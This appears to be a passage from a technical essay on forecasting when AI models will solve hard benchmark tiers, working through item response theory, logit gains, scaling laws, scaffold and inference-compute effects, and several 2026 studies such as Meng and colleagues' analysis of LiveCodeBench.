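On an ordinary test with one attempt per problem, all three models would almost certainly have failed the harder problem. But from the smallest model to the largest, the success rate rose by 2.6 logits on the harder problem and 1.9 on the easier one, so performance improved at least as fast on the harder problem. An average over both problems would hide this, because nearly all of the rise in percentage points comes from the easier one. The size of the harder problem's gain is uncertain because the lowest success rate is equivalent to one success in 1,600 attempts.

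Repeated attempts cost far more for research than for a short program. Epoch AI set a budget of $300 for each attempt on an Erdős problem, so 1,600 attempts at one problem would cost up to $480,000. Partial credit is also hard to define for an open problem, since nobody knows how far an unsuccessful proof was from a correct one. Early warning on the hardest tiers may therefore be possible in principle but too expensive to obtain.

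Multiple-choice tests have an additional problem. Their scores are hard to predict because they also depend on the probability that models put on the wrong choices, according to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024). Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct answer from 10% to 20%, but raises the probability of one wrong answer from 5% to 25%. Its response changes from right to wrong even though it gives the correct answer a higher probability than before. To predict the score, a forecaster has to predict the probabilities of both the correct and the wrong choices.

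### When easy and hard questions move in opposite directions

Wu and Lo offered a different explanation for flat scores that directly challenges the idea of a parallel shift. They used 56 language models and the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and sorted the questions into ten groups by difficulty. Their measure gave partial credit based on the probability a model put on the correct choice relative to the others.

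As compute increased, performance on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while performance on the easiest rose, fell and then rose again. The two patterns roughly cancelled out at first, so the overall score stayed flat. It began to rise sharply at about the point where performance on the easiest questions started to improve again. Wu and Lo found versions of the same pattern on five other sets of questions.

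One question shows how models can get worse before they get better. The task is to complete "The second law of thermodynamics tells us that heat doesn't flow from" by choosing from four options. Models with less than about 3 × 10²² operations of training compute gave the correct option a probability of 18% on average, below the 25% expected from guessing. They gave 29% to the option that would have been correct without the word "doesn't". A model has to understand the sentence fairly well to make this mistake, so a slightly better model does worse than a weaker one.

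Where this happens, new models' scores on hard questions don't follow the pattern of older models' scores on easy ones, so the time lag between tiers can't be inferred from those scores. Wu and Lo therefore fitted each tier separately, using only models below the threshold. They fitted a curve with several bends to the easy third of the questions and a simple U-shaped curve to the hard third, then averaged the two and converted the result to accuracy. On three sets of questions, including MMLU, this predicted the later rise better than fitting a single S-curve to the overall score.

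This is weaker evidence of foresight than it sounds. Wu and Lo chose the two types of curve after seeing the pattern, and they picked the threshold by eye from data that included the rise. On MMLU, the easy curve was too high and the hard curve too low, so their average was more accurate than either one. The U shapes may also come partly from how the questions were sorted. The hard group consists of the questions on which the smaller models did badly, and some of those poor results were probably due to chance, so larger models would not repeat them.

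### Estimating ability and difficulty separately

Truong and colleagues return to a single ability for each model and combine it with a scaling law. Their method, published in 2026, replaces loss with ability as the middle step. In the notation used earlier, with a for a question's discrimination and b for its difficulty, the formulas are:

θ = u × log(C) + v

score = average over questions of σ(a(θ − b))

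Each model family has its own constants u and v, and each question has its own a and b. Once forecasters have estimated the questions' parameters from other models' results, they can estimate a new model's ability from its answers to only 50 questions per benchmark. They can then predict its score on any other set of questions whose parameters they know. The traditional two-step fit, by contrast, has to be redone for every combination of model family and benchmark.

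The first formula also gives an exchange rate between difficulty and compute. If ability rises by 0.5 for each tenfold increase in compute, a question that is 1 unit harder requires 100 times the compute. This rate stays constant, unlike the one in the earlier example, where the loss curve flattened. Truong and colleagues found that ability rose linearly with the logarithm of compute on all ten benchmarks they used, for models of 4 million to 1 billion parameters. Those models are very small by current standards, and a bend too slight to see over this range could cause large errors in forecasts for much larger models.

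Truong and colleagues used data from 6,612 checkpoints (versions of models saved during training) and 37,682 multiple-choice questions. The models were trained on 25 mixtures of data. Five mixtures were used to estimate the questions' parameters and the other 20 to test the method. They recorded the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, which carries more information than whether the model was right or wrong. In simulations of the simplest version, with very little noise, two models were enough to recover the questions' difficulties, compared with at least 64 when the data were only right or wrong.

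The most relevant test for this kind of forecast is predicting results on hard questions from results on easy ones. Truong and colleagues split each benchmark into an easy and a hard half, estimated every test model's ability from the easy half alone, and predicted how its score on the hard half would rise with compute. They also predicted results on ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, from abilities on its companion set, ARC Easy. The predicted curves shown as examples closely follow the actual ones, and the abilities estimated from the two ARC sets have a correlation of 0.99. They chart the average gap between predicted and actual curves but give no overall figure. The gap is also hard to judge without knowing how much the scores changed, because a flat line would also have a small error on a hard set where small models barely improve.

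The method did less well at predicting which data mixture would give the best 1-billion-parameter model. It matched the best traditional method on three benchmarks and beat the alternatives on four. On the remaining three (BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande), it found no useful trend. Truong and colleagues attribute this to the questions being nearly all alike in difficulty and discrimination, so that the answers give little information about a model's ability.

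The predictions for the hard half used difficulty estimates based on other models' answers to the same questions, and those models were as large as the ones being predicted. The test therefore shows that ability measured on easy questions predicts performance on hard ones when the difficulty of the hard ones is already known. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the method to established benchmarks. In a smaller experiment with repeated attempts, they removed the questions that models almost never solved, much as OpenAI had left out its 15 hardest problems. Hex avoided this limitation only because the board's size was known in advance.

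### Why compute no longer tracks model generation

All of these forecasts hold the training method fixed and vary the compute. Jones used one algorithm throughout, and OpenAI trained its small models in the same way as GPT-4. Successive generations of commercial models also differ in method, and Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new records.

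backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the limit of 10²⁶ operations includes the training that follows pretraining, and that many of the models used considerably less. Outsiders had often assumed higher figures. Vladimir Nesov, commenting in that thread, had estimated 3 × 10²⁶ operations for the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 models, but now thinks that several of them were below 10²⁶. Companies rarely publish these figures, so forecasters who plot capability against compute often rely on guesses that could be wrong by a factor of three or more.

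A better algorithm changes the first step of the forecast. If a new method reaches the same loss with a third of the compute, the loss curve moves left by about half an order of magnitude, and a forecast based on the old curve predicts success too late. Forecasters commonly correct for this by multiplying actual compute by an efficiency factor and using the result, called "effective compute", in the formulas.

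That works well only if the factor is the same at every scale, and often it isn't. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many innovations help little or not at all in small training runs but a lot in large ones. In Davidson's made-up example, a method improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. A developer who tested it only on small models would hardly notice the benefit, and a scaling law fitted to those models would underestimate how well a large model performs.

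The second step no longer works either, because reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining, raises a model's scores without changing its pretraining loss. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes the losses of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 as roughly equal, but the models scored 127 and 149 on the same index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a forecast from loss would have put the two in the wrong order. Anthropic ran the evaluations with varying settings, so small differences on the index are unreliable, but the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is large.

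A two-step forecast with a fixed conversion from loss to scores can be badly wrong over several model generations. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the pretraining losses of the company's models and argues that progress in prediction is the key to understanding progress in AI. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the losses of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, though GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later. Such a forecast would have predicted almost no improvement over that time, yet METR's time horizon grew about 60-fold between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

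In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is seven times as fast. Radar Digital gives METR's range for the increase as four to ten times. If compute grows at a steady rate, a power law predicts that the loss will fall more and more slowly, because each tenfold increase in compute lowers it by less than the one before. Either compute grew much faster than before or the training methods improved, and in both cases a scaling law fitted to the earlier models would have missed the change.

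The cause is disputed. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the simplest explanation is a backlog. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then in March 2026 released a model that combined two years of accumulated research, and followed it with several larger training runs in quick succession. That would be a one-time catch-up, and the rate should fall again once the backlog is used up. Mowshowitz reports, but doubts, Toby Ord's suggestion that the shape of the curve may be partly a measurement artefact. OpenAI admits, however, that the set of code on which it measures the loss is small.

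The forecast dates depend heavily on which of these explanations is right. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.76 for the model that began to produce major results in mathematics, and reports that OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take five months at the recent rate and over three years at the earlier one.

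A forecaster who correctly predicted when loss would reach 0.69 still wouldn't know which tasks a model could then solve. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI could link mathematical breakthroughs to a loss of 0.76 only after they had happened. Kaplan still considers loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. That is useful to a developer planning its next run with a familiar method. An outside forecaster who wants to predict when models will solve a hard tier of tasks also has to predict what reinforcement learning will add, which can't be inferred from the loss.

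## Testing whether all difficulty tiers shift together

A forecast that borrows one tier's trend for another relies on a parallel shift of the difficulty-response curve. A forecaster can check this on past results in four steps:

1. Sort the tasks into tiers using a difficulty measure fixed in advance, such as human completion time or a contest's own labels.
2. Fit a Rasch model in which a single ability rises from older AI models to newer ones and each task's difficulty stays fixed.
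3. Use the fitted abilities to predict how much each tier's score should have risen.
4. Compare the predicted gains with the observed ones. If the hard tier gained more than predicted, newer models have an extra advantage on hard tasks. If it gained less, a forecast based on the easier tiers will predict success too early.

Suppose an older model scores 80%, 40% and 10% on the easy, middle and hard tiers, and a newer one scores 92%, 65% and 30%. The easy and middle tiers both gained about 1 logit. The same gain would take the hard tier from 10% to 24%, so its actual score of 30% is 0.3 logits higher than a parallel shift would give. But if the hard tier has only 50 tasks, a score of 30% has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points, so chance could easily explain the 6-point difference. Detecting an effect of this size requires many models and hundreds of tasks.

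The test also requires some successes in the hard tier. If every model fails every task in a tier, a forecaster can test only the easier tiers and has to assume that the unsolved one will shift with them.

### The apparent move towards hard tasks in METR's data

Meng and colleagues ran this test on METR's original task suite, using results from about 33 models released up to November 2025. The table gives the gains in percentage points a year, before and after the first reasoning model came out in September 2024:

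| Human time | Before | After | After, predicted from one rising ability | Observed minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 10 | about 0 | 2.0 | −2 |
| 1 to 4 minutes | 18 | 17 | 31.3 | −14 |
| 4 to 15 minutes | 12 | 22 | 28.7 | −7 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 6 | 37 | 38.8 | −2 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 3.5 | 27 | 25.6 | +1 |
| Over 4 hours | 0.3 | 21 | 12.9 | +8 |

Judging by the observed gains alone, progress seems to have moved to harder tasks. The fastest-improving tier used to be tasks of 1 to 4 minutes, and after September 2024 it was tasks of 15 minutes to an hour.

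Most of this is the floor-and-ceiling effect described earlier. For a tier of equally hard tasks with a current score of p, the logistic curve gives:

yearly gain in score ≈ p(1 − p) × yearly gain in logits

If a tier gains a steady 1.6 logits a year, its score rises at a rate of 6 points a year when it is at 4%, and 37 points a year when it is at 36%. Scores on tasks of 15 minutes to an hour accelerated in this way, even though ability grows at a constant rate. At 99%, a tier's score rises by less than 2 points a year, which is why progress on the shortest tasks stalled. Meng and colleagues compare this with the dispute over emergent abilities, where the choice of score also made steady progress look sudden.

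The fitted model correctly identifies the tier that improved fastest after September 2024, but it leaves 8 points a year unexplained on the longest tasks. This gap led Meng and colleagues to run a second test. They treat it as the one feature that the single ability doesn't fully explain, but the prediction for tasks of 1 to 4 minutes is further off, in the opposite direction. The two errors may be related, because fitting one model to all the tiers requires a compromise between them. An extra gain on hard tasks can raise the estimated abilities of newer AI models, so their results on easier tasks fall below the prediction. Some short tasks might also have faults that keep scores below 100%, which would also make results on the easier tiers lower than predicted.

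### An extra gain on hard programming problems

The second test avoids this compromise by estimating ability without using the hard tasks. Meng and colleagues used LiveCodeBench, where a model reads a competitive-programming problem and writes a solution without a scaffold. They collected results for 66 models on 1,055 problems, of which 322 were easy, 383 medium and 350 hard. Fourteen of the models came out before September 2024 and 52 after.

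The older models solved 3.8% of the hard problems per attempt and the newer ones 27.6%, a rise of about 2.3 logits. To find out how much of this went beyond general improvement, Meng and colleagues first estimated each model's ability from the easy and medium problems. They then held those abilities fixed and fitted the results on the hard problems with:

logit(p) = aθ + c + δ

Here θ is the model's ability, a is the steepness of the hard problems relative to the others, and c is a separate constant for each problem that reflects its difficulty. The last term, δ (delta), applies only to models released from September 2024 onwards. If the tiers shift in parallel, a is 1 and δ is 0.

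A positive δ is an example of differential item functioning, in which a group does better or worse on certain tasks than its overall ability predicts. Exam designers look for it when they suspect a question favours one group of students over another of equal ability. Here the groups are older and newer AI models.

With a = 1, the estimate of δ is +0.40 logits (95% interval 0.16 to 0.67). This is less than a fifth of the total rise on hard problems. The estimate was +0.45 before correcting for a small upward bias caused by error in the ability estimates.

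Holding ability fixed makes a large difference. Meng and colleagues simulated data with a true extra gain of 0.5 logits, fitted an ordinary two-parameter model to all the problems together, and looked for the gain in the residuals. They recovered only 0.016 logits, because the model had absorbed the rest by estimating newer models as more able and hard problems as easier and steeper. Finding no pattern in the residuals of a standard item response fit is therefore weak evidence that the tiers moved in parallel.

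The change of 0.40 logits that Meng and colleagues estimated for the hard tier can be compared with changes in question difficulty between languages. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) measured this differential item functioning and found that a question's difficulty differed from that of its English version by an average of 1.14 logits on MGSM, a set of school maths problems, and 1.50 logits on MMLU. A change of 0.40 logits would therefore be unremarkable for a single question. But Meng and colleagues' estimate is an average over the whole tier, where changes in single questions can go in either direction and partly cancel out.

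Meng and colleagues also compared older and newer models of similar ability without assuming a logistic curve. The newer models had 1.84 times the odds of solving a hard problem, a gain of 0.61 logits. The two groups overlap only at the lower end of the ability range, so the comparison leaves out the strongest new models.

When Meng and colleagues gave every result equal weight regardless of the number of attempts, the extra gain vanished (−0.05), which seemed to contradict the main result. But most of the older models had ten attempts at each problem, while most of the newer ones had only one. In simulated data with the same uneven attempts and a true gain of 0.45, the equal-weight method estimated the gain at −0.09 and the original method estimated it at 0.50. The equal-weight result is therefore about what we would expect if the extra gain is real.

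### What counts as hard on LiveCodeBench

The problems in LiveCodeBench's hard tier are only moderately difficult. Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, took difficulty labels from the contest websites and left out problems likely to be too difficult for even the best models. They used only the beginner contests from AtCoder, and only problems rated up to 500. They used the two lowest divisions from Codeforces, where "hard" means a rating of 1,000 to 1,300. The extra gain therefore comes from problems that models were beginning to solve, and it might be larger, smaller or absent on the hardest problems.

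The result holds for both problem sources that Meng and colleagues separate. The gain is about 0.79 logits on the 453 problems they attribute to Codeforces and 0.30 on the 602 from AtCoder. Most of the 453 are probably mislabeled LeetCode problems, because when Jain and colleagues counted their problems in May 2024, only 9 of 511 came from Codeforces and 235 came from LeetCode. This doesn't affect the combined estimate, but the comparison provides little evidence about Codeforces.

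Models may also have seen some of the problems in training. Jain and colleagues found that several models, including GPT-4o, scored much lower on LeetCode problems published after the models' training data ended. When Meng and colleagues kept only problems published after each model's release, the extra gain rose to 0.67 logits before correction. That check used about 15% of the data and tested each model on a different set of problems, so it is mainly evidence that memorised answers are unlikely to have created the effect.

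### Why the steepness had to be fixed

Meng and colleagues set the value of a themselves because they could not separate it from δ with their data. Suppose the older models have an average ability of 0 and the newer ones 2, and that success on the hard tier rises from −3 logits (5%) to −0.6 (35%), a gain of 2.4. Two explanations fit these averages exactly. Hard problems could be as steep as the others, with the newer models getting an extra gain of 0.4 logits (δ = 0.4). Or hard problems could be 1.2 times as steep (a = 1.2), which turns 2 units of ability into 2.4 logits with no extra gain.

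Differences in ability among the older models, and among the newer ones, could in principle settle the matter. In practice they were too small. When Meng and colleagues estimated both values together, δ was positive or negative depending on where the fitting software started its search. They therefore reported δ for several fixed values of a:

| Steepness of hard problems (a) | Extra gain (δ), in logits | 95% interval |
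|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | +1.35 | 1.15 to 1.58 |
| 0.83 | +0.74 | 0.48 to 0.99 |
| 1.00 | +0.40 | 0.16 to 0.67 |
| about 1.22 | 0 | |

The effect would disappear if hard problems were about a fifth steeper than easy and medium ones. Meng and colleagues consider this unlikely because their best estimate of the relative steepness, a, is 0.83, and they describe the result for a = 1, +0.40, as conservative. But the margin may be smaller than it appears, because the same kind of fit returned 0.83 in one of their simulations where the true value was 1. If their estimate is too low by a similar amount, the true value is close to 1, and +0.40 is a central estimate rather than a conservative one.

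Under both explanations, the hard tier gained 2.4 logits while ability rose by 2, so the tiers did not shift in parallel. But the explanations lead to different forecasts. The next 2 units of ability will add another 2.4 logits if hard problems are 1.2 times as steep, but only 2 if the newer models had a one-time advantage.

Some evidence suggests that the advantage kept growing. When Meng and colleagues replaced the before-and-after comparison with a steady trend, they estimated an extra gain on hard problems of about 1.03 logits a year. Moving the dividing date from spring 2024 to the start of 2025 also raised the estimate, from 0.20 to 0.67. But greater steepness would also produce a growing advantage, and a trend from such a short period is risky to extend. Extending it by three years would add about 3 logits to a forecast for the hard tier, far more than the data can support.

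The extra gain also depends on the starting tier. Before correction, it was 0.72 logits when Meng and colleagues estimated ability from easy problems alone, and 0.32 when they used only medium ones. The departure from a parallel shift seems to grow with the distance between tiers, which suggests borrowing a trend from the tier just below the target.

### Why the interval across model families includes zero

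The interval of 0.16 to 0.67 reflects uncertainty about the choice of problems. To calculate it, Meng and colleagues used a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new set of problems at random from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, and redoes the analysis each time. They did the same with contests, models and model families (all the models from one developer):

| What they redrew | Number of groups | 95% interval for the extra gain, in logits |
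|---|---|---|
| Problems | 1,055 | 0.16 to 0.67 |
| Contests | about 100 | 0.11 to 0.70 |
| Models | 66 | 0.09 to 0.60 |
| Model families (uncorrected) | 11 | −0.25 to 0.73 |

The last interval includes zero partly because there are only 11 families and partly because one of them, OpenAI, affects the estimate much more than the others. OpenAI supplied 18 of the 66 models. Removing them lowers the uncorrected estimate from 0.45 to 0.15, whereas removing any other family leaves it between 0.44 and 0.55. About 35% of random sets of 11 families, drawn with repeats, contain no OpenAI models, so low estimates are common.

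Some of OpenAI's influence comes from the mix of models rather than from faster progress on hard problems within the company. Meng and colleagues tested this by comparing newer models only with older ones from the same developer, which was possible for Anthropic, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Qwen. The extra gain was 0.52 logits (interval 0.21 to 0.76) with OpenAI included and 0.19 logits (interval −0.10 to 0.51) without it.

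The evidence is therefore fairly good that these 66 models, as a group, gained more on hard problems than a parallel shift predicts. The evidence is weak for any single developer other than OpenAI, so a forecast for a new company's models should allow for the possibility of no extra gain. Meng and colleagues also tried many versions of the analysis before settling on this one, which makes a chance finding more likely than the intervals imply.

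An attempt to repeat the test in mathematics, using five contests from 2025, failed. Between 35 and 67 models had attempted each contest, but at most two came from before September 2024. The contests also had no independent measure of each problem's difficulty, only its position in the contest. Developers have since withdrawn the leading older models, so nobody can collect the missing results. Anyone who wants to run this test on the next generation should record current models' results on hard tiers while those models are still available.

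### New scaffolds arrive with new models

The most important forecasts are about agents that work through long tasks. The test is harder to interpret for these agents than on LiveCodeBench because evaluators usually run new models in new scaffolds. If newer models do unexpectedly well on long tasks, the reason could be the model, the scaffold or both.

The overlap is almost complete in METR's data. Meng and colleagues looked for a scaffold that METR had used both before and after September 2024. On the longest tasks, only one newer model had been run with that scaffold, and it wasn't a reasoning model. In the full data, they found a statistically significant extra gain of 9 percentage points a year on hard tasks, but they could not attribute it to the models. On SWE-bench Verified, with 134 submissions, the extra gain was 2.3 points a year and not statistically significant.

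A better scaffold can distort the test if it helps more with some tasks than others. For example, one that summarises earlier work when a model runs out of space would help with eight-hour tasks but make no difference to five-minute ones. If a scaffold adds the same number of logits to every task, as Ge and colleagues assume in their formula, it raises measured ability and the tiers still move together.

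Changing the scaffold can shift scores enough to matter. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. The difference is 0.38 logits, almost the same as the entire extra gain on LiveCodeBench. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a larger gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, where it scored 33% with little effort to get the best out of the model and 62.2% with a lot, a difference of 1.2 logits.

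Small tests can exaggerate these effects. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing one scaffold setting lowered GPT-4o's score from 66.7% to 40%, a difference of only four tasks out of 15. A complete rerun of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with identical settings raised its score from 73.3% to 86.7%, a difference of two tasks. Run-to-run variation could therefore account for half of GPT-4o's drop, which was the largest scaffold effect.

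There is less evidence on whether scaffolds favour hard tasks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that a new scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without improving its overall score. The effect varies by benchmark. On a scale where 1 means that different scaffolds rank models identically, agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, though the second figure is very uncertain (its interval runs from almost 0 to 0.58). These results show that scaffolds don't add the same number of logits to every task, but the tasks that benefit may not be the hard ones. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* lists the interaction between scaffold and task difficulty as an open question.

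A forecaster can measure the models' own progress by running older and newer models in the same scaffold. This may underestimate the performance users will see, because developers design new scaffolds to suit their new models. A forecast of real performance has to include gains from both.

### One scaffold, three generations

The UK AI Security Institute ran such a comparison in June 2026 for *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. It tested three successive models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks, using the same scaffold and token limits for every model. It also included earlier results from ten models on 71 computer-security challenges, collected in a very similar way.

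A task counted as unlocked if a model solved it in at least two separate runs, which excludes single lucky successes. By this measure, gains leaned towards harder tasks on four of the six benchmarks. This appears at first to be stronger evidence against a parallel shift than the LiveCodeBench result, because it covers agents and several subjects.

But the researchers measured the gains in percentage points and not in logits. Their regression was:

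chance of unlocking = constant + g × generation + e × ease + i × generation × ease

Generation runs from the oldest model to the newest, and ease is the share of runs in which the other models typically solve the task. A negative i means that harder tasks gained more percentage points. The table converts their estimates into gains from the oldest model to the newest, and adds the average solve rate where the study gives one:

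| Benchmark | Gain on a task of average difficulty | Additional gain on a task with a solve rate 25 points lower | Average solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-security challenges | 49 points | 19 points | not given |
| FrontierMath | 63 points | 19 points | 63% |
| TerminalBench | 25 points | 10 points | 66% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 4 points | 1 point (not significant) | 67% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 19 points | 0 points | 42% |
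| HealthBench | 10 points | −1 point (not significant) | 50% |

A parallel shift can produce the same pattern. If every task gains 1 logit, a task at 90% rises by 6 points and a task at 50% by 23. A regression in percentage points would show larger gains on harder tasks, even though the curve had kept its shape. Counting unlocked tasks leaves even less room to measure gains, because with only five independent runs, a model that solves a task half the time would already unlock it in 81% of cases.

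The average solve rates support this explanation. On the three benchmarks where models solve more than 60% of tasks, many of the easier tasks are near the ceiling, and gains are larger on harder tasks. On the two where models solve half or fewer, some of the hardest tasks are near the floor, and gains are not larger on harder tasks. Five benchmarks are too few for a confident conclusion, and FrontierMath contributed only 12 problems. Still, we would expect these results if the scale of measurement produced most of the apparent extra gain on harder tasks.

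Another weakness is that the researchers estimated difficulty from the solve rates of the models they were testing, although they left out each model's own results when estimating difficulty for that model. Human labels or completion times would avoid this circularity. The design is otherwise well suited to testing for a parallel shift in agents, because it removes differences in scaffold. Refitting the same runs in logits, with difficulty fixed in advance, would give a much more useful answer.

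### Inference compute can hide or create a difference

The June 2026 study was mainly about inference compute, the computation a model uses while working on a task. On FrontierMath, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved scores by an average of 11.7 percentage points. On SWE-bench Pro, raising it from about 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 percentage points.

Newer models tend to make better use of a large budget. On FrontierMath, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 stopped improving at smaller budgets than later models did, and most of the later models were still improving at higher budgets. Newer models' scores also rose faster with additional tokens on the computer-security challenges and TerminalBench, but hardly any faster on Humanity's Last Exam.

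The token limit can change the result of a parallel-shift test. Suppose every hard task takes at least 5 million tokens to solve. With a limit of 1 million, old and new models all score zero on the hard tier, so progress appears only on the easier tiers. With a limit of 10 million, the newer models start to solve hard tasks. Raising the limit only for the new models overstates progress on the hard tier, because part of the gain comes from the extra tokens. It is safest to test every generation at the same limits and to repeat the test at several of them.

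LiveCodeBench has this problem too. It has no scaffold, but reasoning models write long chains of reasoning before answering, so the newer models in the data used more inference compute per attempt. To test whether extra computation explained the result, Meng and colleagues counted a hard problem as solved by an older model if any of its ten attempts succeeded, while still judging newer models on their usual attempts. This raised the older models' success rate only from 3.8% to 7.0%, far below the newer models' 27.6%. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have risen to about 20%, so the older models were mostly failing the same problems repeatedly.

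An extra gain of 0.57 logits remained after this adjustment, with an interval of 0.35 to 0.78. So more attempts can't explain the effect, but longer reasoning within each attempt could. That distinction may not matter for a forecast of what models will achieve in normal use, but it does if the forecaster expects reasoning to stop getting longer, for example because of cost. The extra gain on hard problems might then stop too.

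### Tiers that depend on the results

*Intelligence per Watt* appears to show the opposite of the LiveCodeBench result, with the hardest tier falling behind. On reasoning questions, the local models it tracked from 2023 to 2025 gained 24, 38 and 54 percentage points on the three easiest levels. Their scores rose from 7.9% to 31.7% on level 4, but only from 3.3% to 4.7% on level 5.

Scores rose by 1.7 logits on level 4 and 0.4 on level 5, so the floor explains only part of the gap. A forecaster who trusted these figures would conclude that performance on the hardest reasoning questions was improving less than a quarter as fast as performance on the level below.

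Much of the difference comes from how the levels are defined. A question's level depends on which models could solve it in August 2025, and level 5 consists of the 134 questions that none could solve. The level 5 score in 2025 therefore had to be low, however much models had improved on hard questions in general. Any hard question that the 2025 models had learned to solve went into a lower level and raised the gain there.

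The same problem affects the chat queries. All four levels gained between about 4 and 6 logits, but this is weak evidence of a parallel shift because the high final scores partly result from how the queries were labeled, and the difference between 98% and 99% is 0.7 logits. The study also reports inconsistent reasoning scores, with a chart caption giving 85% to 92% on levels 3 and 4 and 51% on level 5, far above the scores in the text.

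Using the oldest models to define the tiers would reverse the bias. Some tasks would be in the hard tier only because the 2023 models happened to fail them, and newer models would solve some of those even without any real improvement, so the hard tier's gain would be overstated. Difficulty labels from people avoid both errors, so Meng and colleagues' estimate of 0.40 logits, though uncertain, is better evidence about the shape of progress than the much larger differences between levels in *Intelligence per Watt*.

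## Calculating when a hard tier will fall

To put a date on a hard tier, a forecaster needs its difficulty b, the best model's current ability θ, and the growth rate g, which is how many logits of ability models gain in a year:

years to 50% success = (b − θ) / g

An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so models have to gain another ln 4, or about 1.39 logits:

years to 80% success = (b − θ + ln 4) / g

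This is the same arithmetic as for time horizons, with logits in place of doublings. If the best model already solves part of the tier, its score p gives the gap directly:

b − θ = ln((1 − p)/p)

The growth rate, g, has to come from an easier tier, where scores have already passed through the middle of the range. If the best score on that tier rose from 27% to 73% in a year, g is 2 logits a year. Using that rate for the hard tier assumes a parallel shift, but a modest departure from this assumption changes the forecast date only slightly. An extra gain of 0.4 logits, as on LiveCodeBench, would bring the date forward by two or three months.

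### One success in 20 tasks

Suppose the best model solves 1 of 20 equally hard tasks, and its results on the tasks are independent. Its score of 5% is 2.9 logits below 50%. If models gain 2 logits a year, they will reach 50% in about 1.5 years and 80% in about 2.2 years.

One success in 20 tasks is weak evidence about the true rate. A model with a 25% chance on each task would solve at most one about 2.5% of the time, and a model with a 0.13% chance would solve at least one about as often. The 95% interval for the rate is therefore about 0.1% to 25%, which puts the date when models reach 50% between 0.6 and 3.3 years away. The late end is further from the central estimate because 0.13% is 3.7 logits below the observed 5%, while 25% is only 1.8 logits above it. Five successes in 100 tasks would give the same score but narrow the range to between 1.0 and 2.0 years.

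If the tasks differ in difficulty, the central date is later. Suppose the difficulties follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 logits. A score of 5% then comes mostly from the easiest few tasks, and the average task is 4.4 logits above the model's ability instead of 2.9. Models reach 50% in 2.2 years and 80% in 3.3.

The Erdős problems are a real example of this. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* describes a selection of 68 problems from 652 open ones. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68. If the problems were equally difficult and models improved by 2 logits a year, models would solve half of them in about 21 months, with an interval of 13 to 34 months. But the problems clearly differ in difficulty, so the later part of that range is more plausible.

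### No successes in 20 tasks

When the best model solves nothing, the formula gives an infinite gap, because the logit of zero is negative infinity. A bound on the true success rate still gives a minimum gap. A model with a 14% chance on each of 20 tasks would fail them all about 5% of the time, so 14% is a one-sided 95% upper bound on the true rate. The gap to 50% is then at least 1.8 logits, which puts the earliest date for 50% about 0.9 years away and the earliest date for 80% about 1.6 years away.

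A score of zero on a hard tier does not set a latest date for when the tier will fall. A model with a 1% chance of solving each task and a model with a one-in-a-million chance would both usually score zero, but at 2 logits a year the first would take 2.3 years to reach a 50% chance and the second would take 6.9.

For larger tiers, dividing 3 by the number of tasks gives roughly the same bound. The four other models that attempted the 68 Erdős problems solved none, so their rates are probably below 4.3%, and the earliest date for solving half of them is about a year and a half after those models. The bound is weaker when tasks are related. If the 20 tasks were five problems in four near-identical versions each, solving none would rule out only rates above 45%, and the earliest date would be about a month away.

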